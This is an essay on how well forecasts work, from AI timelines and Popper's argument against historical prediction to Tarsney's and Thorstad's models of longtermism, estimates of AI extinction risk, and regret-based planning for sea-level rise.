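Forecasters still disagree by decades about when AI will match people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's latest answers, collected in April and May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question will be settled when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

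The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it does happen, an even chance by 2050. The superforecasters' corresponding year was 2047. People often repeat such dates without the condition. On the experts' figures, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to progress much faster. They forecast when there will be an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after that, and Lifland about two. By April, Kokotajlo's date was 2028, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

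The investor Nathan Benaich ends the *State of AI Report 2026* with nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last, "AGI 2027", is the boldest current forecast and the least checkable because, as Lee points out, it comes with no definition. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he marked two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He counts every condition in a prediction, not only the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to count.

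The Forecasting Research Institute's panel still seems to underestimate near-term progress. Its members also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The experts' median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The median expert also thought AI wouldn't reach eight hours until 2030. METR reported in November that its time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% figure has kept that pace since May, it passed eight hours in the autumn.

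Past errors vary too much in size to be used to correct the panel's date for AGI. The Millennium problem seems to have taken about 6% of the time researchers had expected, the Putnam 28%, school essays about 70%, and laundry more than 160%. If you apply those ratios to the 24 years between 2026 and 2050, AGI would arrive in 2027, 2033, 2043 or after 2064.

The laundry figure matters least here, since the panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work. But the definition also requires AI to beat good professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which it does so. Even great progress in mathematics doesn't bring that date forward if AI is still worse than a good manager at handling a dispute between two departments. The record is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner than the panel does, but it gives little indication of how much sooner.

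### From what AI can do to what it changes

Most of the forecasts that turned out too slow were about mathematics and programming, where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Companies can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. Checkable tasks also make good forecasting questions, so the published record probably exaggerates how far people have underestimated AI in general.

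Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of the transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital could have an AI that reads scans better than its doctors and still take years to change its staffing, its legal responsibilities and how it treats patients. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

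The evidence so far fits their view. Todd and most other forecasters, who were wrong about FrontierMath, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Revenue is better evidence of social effects than a test score, because it shows that customers find AI worth paying for. But $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world economy.

That doesn't prove that the effects will stay small. They could be late, and AI that does the work of managers and engineers might help organisations adapt faster than they adapted to earlier inventions. The forecasting panel now expects slightly larger effects than it did before. It rates technologies' effect on society on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a seven and electricity is an eight. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters'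 from 7.50 to 7.89.

Nobody can settle those ratings until 2040, and even then people will disagree about whether AI has mattered as much as electricity. Todd's results come from forecasts about the next year or two. They are a good reason to discount claims that AI won't be able to do some well-defined mental task by 2030, but they barely help us choose between two accounts of society in 2060.

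## Is a claim about the far future useful if it cannot be checked?

Some of today's decisions will still have effects in the year 3000 and long after. A government that buries nuclear waste has to choose a site now, although the waste will stay dangerous for many thousands of years and nobody alive today will find out whether the site contained it. If nobody can know anything about so distant a time, the government has no reason to prefer one site to another.

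### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that history follows laws, which scholars can discover and use to foretell its next stages. Marx's prediction that communism would replace capitalism is the best-known example. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had developed the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface he announced that he had since refuted it. The refutation has three main steps:

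1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. According to Mises Wire, Popper thought that if we could predict a future discovery, we would already know it, so it wouldn't be a future discovery. For example, someone who predicted the full theory of relativity in 1800 would have invented it then.

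That argument is convincing for the content of a discovery, but people can predict a lot about future knowledge without knowing its content. When biologists started the Human Genome Project in 1990, they knew how to find the sequence of human DNA and expected to have it within about 15 years. They finished in 2003. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs don't even require a known method. Engineers make solar panels cheaper by learning things, and the cost trend has been regular enough to forecast although nobody knew what they would learn.

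Knowledge also influences some parts of history more than others. New vaccines, crops and contraceptives changed the numbers of births and deaths between 1958 and 2000, yet the UN's 1958 projection of world population in 2000 was within 4% of the actual figure.

Popper allowed that economists can predict what will happen under certain conditions, and he ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences the outcome. We therefore can't tell from his argument how predictable any particular thing is.

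Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pressed this point in arguing about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. He objected that astronomers and climate scientists already make some long-run predictions, so the question is whether longtermists need predictions of that kind or harder ones. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* summarizes his objections and defends Popper against them.

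Popper observed that historicists were impressed by how far ahead astronomers could forecast the planets' positions. But planets follow the same few laws whatever anyone learns, while people change what they do when they learn something new. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) calls history and society a "heterogeneous, plastic, and contingent compound" that eludes prediction. Popper's argument is much stronger against a detailed story about life in 2300 than against a claim that would hold whatever people discover, where it is weak.

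### Limits on the far future

Physics can support some claims about the far future that we cannot check. If the world economy doubled every 25 years, it would double 400 times in 10,000 years and grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10⁴⁰ times as much output as the whole world produces today. Hanson has used arithmetic like this to argue that growth at today's rates must be a brief phase of history.

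He has also argued from natural selection that if many independent groups eventually settle other stars, the groups that spread fastest will hold most of the newly settled territory, whatever languages they speak or machines they use. This conclusion requires that the groups differ, pass on their habits and compete freely. A single government that controlled all the settlers could prevent this outcome.

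Basic economic theory supports conditional predictions, which even Popper allowed. If people could copy a skilled worker as cheaply as they copy software, and anyone were free to do so, competition should push that worker's wages down towards the cost of running another copy. The theory doesn't establish whether such copying will ever be possible.

In his essay *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological progress effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic ability that some possible technology could give them. This avoids Popper's objection because it doesn't require anyone to know how the technologies will work. But the conjecture has no date, and nobody knows which abilities are possible. This is close to Brooks's complaint that people treat distant technologies as magic.

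Nobody alive can check a claim about the year 12,000, but physicists can now test the laws it depends on. If someone found a way to send a signal faster than light, many claims about space settlement would fail immediately. Sandberg's talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021), discussed where Popper's critique goes too far and in what sense people can study long-range futures in a falsifiable way. Testing the premises of a distant claim seems to be the most promising way to make such study falsifiable.

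But these limits leave an enormous range of futures open, and they rarely tell anyone what to do. To guide a choice, a prediction has to be about something that matters and that we can change. A 2019 draft of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, predicts that the observable universe will contain more than 100 and fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ stars a billion years from now. That is almost certainly true, but we can't do much about the number of stars. Tarsney also points out that if you shine a laser pointer into the sky, you can predict roughly where some of its light will be in a billion years. You control that outcome, but it doesn't matter to anyone.

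### How good does a forecast have to be?

A prediction can meet those conditions and still be very weak. Suppose geologists give one proposed nuclear waste site a 3% chance of leaking within 10,000 years and another a 2% chance. Both figures could be badly wrong. If the sites cost the same, the government should still choose the second, unless it has reason to think the geologists ranked them in the wrong order. If the second site cost $5 billion more, the same forecast might be too weak to justify the expense.

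How good a forecast has to be depends on the decision. Karnofsky relied on this when he called the forecasting record of three science fiction writers "fine", since he needed only enough accuracy to make a very important claim worth attention. Longtermists go further and argue that the future is so large that even a very faint ability to influence it outweighs everything else.

### The chance that an effect disappears

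The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* tests that argument with numbers. Tarsney imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to spend. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. The philanthropist could instead try to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example by paying for research on new pathogens. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this research that come after the next 1,000 years.

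The research helps only if humanity survives those 1,000 years because of it. Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole period, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. People will work about 10¹⁶ hours in that time, and $1 million pays for about 20,000 of them, or two trillionths of the total. The money would therefore raise the chance of survival by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the case for longtermism harder to establish.

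Even if the research saves humanity, something could later cancel the benefit. A war might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. After either event, the world is in the same state whether or not the philanthropist paid for the research. If the yearly rate of such events is r, the chance that the benefit lasts at least t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 90% for 1,000 years, 37% for 10,000 and about 0.005% for 100,000.

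The expected value of the research is

p × ∫ (v + u × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference, v is the value of life on Earth each year, u is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars people have settled by year t. The integral adds up the value of every year until the last stars burn out.

If humanity never leaves the solar system, n(t) is zero and the result is very nearly p × v / r. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion healthy years of life per year, roughly today's level. This makes p × v equal to 0.00012, so the result exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 1 in 83 million. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species will evolve on Earth could exceed it even without any catastrophes.

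The result changes if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so over much of the range of r, dividing r by ten multiplies the value of the research by about 10,000. The research is then worth more than the health programmes if r is below about 1 in 7,400.

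This table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes:

| Yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

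Nobody knows which row is right, and Tarsney doesn't choose one. He reports that published estimates of the current risk of extinction generally imply at least 1 in 10,000 a year, which is close to the threshold if people settle the stars and far above it if they don't. On his cautious assumptions, then, the longtermist argument works only if the distant future is about as safe as the present is on the most optimistic estimates, or safer. Bernard's data on forecasting error over 20 years don't help here, because they measure how well people predict an effect, not how long the effect lasts.

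But Tarsney's cautious assumptions matter a lot. If $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and life in the solar system became 100 times as valuable as it is today, the research would be the better choice at any rate below 0.6% a year, even if nobody settled another star.

A related model shows why survival is an unusually favourable example. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that historical trends no longer apply. At that rate, the trends have an even chance of lasting 34 years. Answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggested a rate of around 0.2%, which would extend this to about 350 years. At either rate, it would be very hard to predict how a research grant will affect people's incomes in the year 3000. But humanity could survive many unpredictable changes,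 so preventing extinction might still have a lasting effect.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Tarsney then argues that relying on a single row of the table is a mistake. Suppose you think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, another 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. The chance of both is one in a million, but if both are true, the research is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes. On average, it is therefore worth at least 47 times as much.

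If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers build computers around each star and run enormous numbers of happy simulated minds on them, the average rises to more than 100 billion times the value of the health programmes. Almost all of that average comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-trillion probability, and even in that scenario the philanthropist's money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference.

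Many people think something has gone wrong when a decision depends on such small probabilities. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the chance of the simulated minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney thinks that estimate is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't prove it. It is hard to see what evidence could prove it, because no forecaster has a track record with probabilities near one in a trillion.

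The grant's chance of saving humanity is tiny partly because the grant is small, just as a single vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election. A government that spent billions on preventing pandemics would have a much better chance than one philanthropist. But spending more on preventing pandemics wouldn't make it more likely that people can settle the stars or simulate minds, so someone who ignores very unlikely scenarios would still ignore those.

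Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of predicting the future is a serious problem for longtermism but not a fatal one. That seems fair for people who accept expected values however small the probabilities. For everyone else, his model mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on r, which nobody can measure.

### Will the effect be good or bad?

Tarsney's model also assumes that the research makes extinction less likely. If it had an equal chance of making extinction more likely, for example because someone could steal a pathogen from the laboratory, p and the value of the research would both be zero, however large the future might be.

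Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that good and bad long-term effects often cancel in this way. His example is Rome's destruction of Carthage, which changed the course of Western civilisation. Even with more than 2,000 years of hindsight, it is very hard to say whether the change was for the better.

Thorstad gives three reasons to doubt long-range forecasts of what will do good. First, forecasters have a mixed record over 20 or 30 years and, outside a few scientific fields, almost no record over centuries. Second, very few economists and risk analysts are willing to forecast that far ahead, which suggests they don't think they can. Third, longtermists have to predict value, which depends on population, health, education and much else. Predicting how many malaria deaths a supply of bed nets will prevent is much easier than predicting whether the nets will make the world better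 in 500 years.

Thorstad also doubts that most effects last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. But some economists think that societies that adopted the plough still divide work between men and women more sharply, and that the slave trade still reduces trust in the parts of Africa it hit hardest. He replies that these findings are rare and disputed. Extinction is different, however, because a species can't recover from it.

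If you had no idea whether an action's distant effects would be good or bad, you might ignore them. Greaves accepts this in *Cluelessness* (2016) for what she calls simple cases. Stopping to let a stranger cross the road could change whom the stranger meets, and so which people are born centuries from now. One of them could become a tyrant, but that could just as easily happen if you drive on. You have no reason to expect either choice to turn out better in the long run, so you can treat the distant effects as cancelling out and stop because it is polite.

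In complex cases, people have reasons to expect long-run good and reasons to expect long-run harm, and don't know how to weigh them. Suppose bed nets do one unit of good this decade by preventing malaria. They also affect population growth, the economy and what governments spend on health. These effects might do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm over the next few centuries. If the two are equally likely, the nets are worth one unit on average. If the chance of harm is 51%, they are worth 1 + 49 − 51, or minus one, and a charity should stop handing them out. If it is 49%, they are worth three.

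Nobody can tell whether the chance that bed nets do more good than harm over several centuries is 51% or 49%. So we can't justify calling good and bad outcomes equally likely, or saying which is more likely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

### The asteroid exception

Thorstad accepts that effects on the far future can sometimes determine what we should do. One example is the Space Guard Survey, a group of projects to find asteroids that might hit the Earth, which the US Congress paid for in the 1990s. For $70 million, astronomers mapped about 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Astronomy has a good record of predictions over centuries, and astronomers know how often such asteroids hit the Earth. It is also hard to see how looking for them could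 do much harm, although some people worry that it could lead to dangerous technology for moving them.

Thorstad assumes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and that at least 10¹³ people could live in the future. He puts the survey's cost at $7 or less for each future life saved, compared with several thousand dollars for the best charities that save lives today. But he seems to leave out the chance of an impact, which he puts at 1 in 6,000 each century. Including it would raise the cost to about $42,000 per life.

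On the lowest estimate of future lives, Congress would have saved more people by funding health programmes instead of the survey. With 10¹⁵ future lives, the survey would cost $420 per life saved, far less than the health programmes, and some estimates are as high as 10⁵⁵. So even in the case with the best forecasts, whether the survey was the better use of money depends on the number of future lives, which is very uncertain.

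A reply to Thorstad in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* mentions the B612 Foundation, a charity that works on asteroid defence. If donating to it is as valuable as the survey was, the exception isn't rare, because anyone who gives to charity could donate to it. But astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids, so another $70 million would probably achieve less than the first.

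Thorstad thinks that most other efforts to prevent extinction are less like the survey, because there is less evidence about the risks from engineered pandemics and AI, and attempts to reduce them can backfire. His example is that effective altruists put $30 million or more into OpenAI hoping to make the AI industry safer, but may instead have helped pay for dangerous systems.

### Should governments use probabilities of extinction?

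Governments, unlike philanthropists, have to justify their decisions to people who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no current estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI can meet that standard.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to support a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. A scientist can calculate a probability from a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists can combine both methods, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the energy of an impact relates to its frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. That leaves the third way, a forecaster's own judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the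 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by AI at least a 12% chance by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it close to zero.

They argue that a track record can't justify these judgments, because scoring someone's forecasts hardly shows whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

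Those huge numbers arise because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. The two forecasters disagree only about events with a true chance below 1%, so only about 1,000 of those questions would matter, and a tournament could ask that many. Researchers can therefore test whether someone exaggerates ordinary rare risks, such as bank failures or dam collapses, but they still can't test whether the person exaggerates the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about extinction.

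Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, notably restrictions on AI development, and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The best reply came from a reader of the essay, who agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is low but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. That is a forecast about something unprecedented too, and they give no better evidence for it than the forecasters they criticize give for theirs.

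A government can also work out how large a risk would have to be before a policy was worth its cost. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would prevent one in ten AI disasters, each of which would cost $100 trillion. The measure pays for itself if the chance of a disaster is above 0.1%. The tournament's median estimates for an AI catastrophe, 2.1% from superforecasters and 12% from experts, are both higher than that, so the government could act without deciding which group to believe. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the chance would have to be above 10%, and the decision would depend on which group the government believed.

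This doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who think even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high. If the true chance were one in a million, the $10 billion measure would cost 1,000 times what it was worth. But an official who refuses to spend the money on those grounds is also relying on a probability, and should explain to the public why they think it is so low.

### Planning for many futures

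Thorstad notes that some analysts, when clients ask about very long-term risks, increasingly list the things that could happen and look for ways to manage them, without estimating how likely each one is. A common approach is to look for a plan that does tolerably well in every future on the list, even if it is not the best plan in any of them.

Imagine a coastal city that has to decide how to deal with the sea over the next two centuries. These are the total costs of four plans, including flood damage, in billions of dollars:

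| Plan | Sea rises 0.5 m | Sea rises 1 m | Sea rises 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| High wall | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Low wall that people can raise later | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Move the city inland | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The planners can compare the cost of each plan with the cost of the best plan for the same future. They call the difference the regret. If the sea rises by 2 m, the high wall is best at $6 billion and the ordinary low wall costs $20 billion, so the low wall has a regret of $14 billion. Across all the futures, the largest regret is $14 billion for the low wall, $5 billion for the high wall, $2 billion for the wall that people can raise and $14 billion for moving. A city that wants to keep its largest regret small should build the wall that people can raise, and it can choose this without knowing how likely each future is.

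But the planners had to decide which futures to list. Suppose someone adds a rise of 5 m, which would overwhelm every wall and cause $40 billion of damage. The largest regret for the wall that people can raise is now $27 billion, because the city would spend $42 billion when moving would have cost $15 billion. The other walls do about as badly. The largest regret for moving is still $14 billion, so moving is now the best choice under the same method.

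Adding one column has reversed the decision, although nobody has said how likely a 5 m rise is. If the other three futures are equally likely, the chance of a 5 m rise must be above about 28% for moving to be cheaper on average than the wall that people can raise. The planners could reasonably leave the column out because they think such a rise is very unlikely, but their choice of columns would then depend on an unstated probability, which nobody could score or argue with.

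The costs in the table are also forecasts. To estimate the damage from a 2 m rise, somebody has to guess how many people will live near the coast and how much their homes will be worth. Flexible plans depend on future people too. The wall that can be raised later is a good choice only if, a century from now, the city still has engineers who know it needs raising and a government willing to pay for it.
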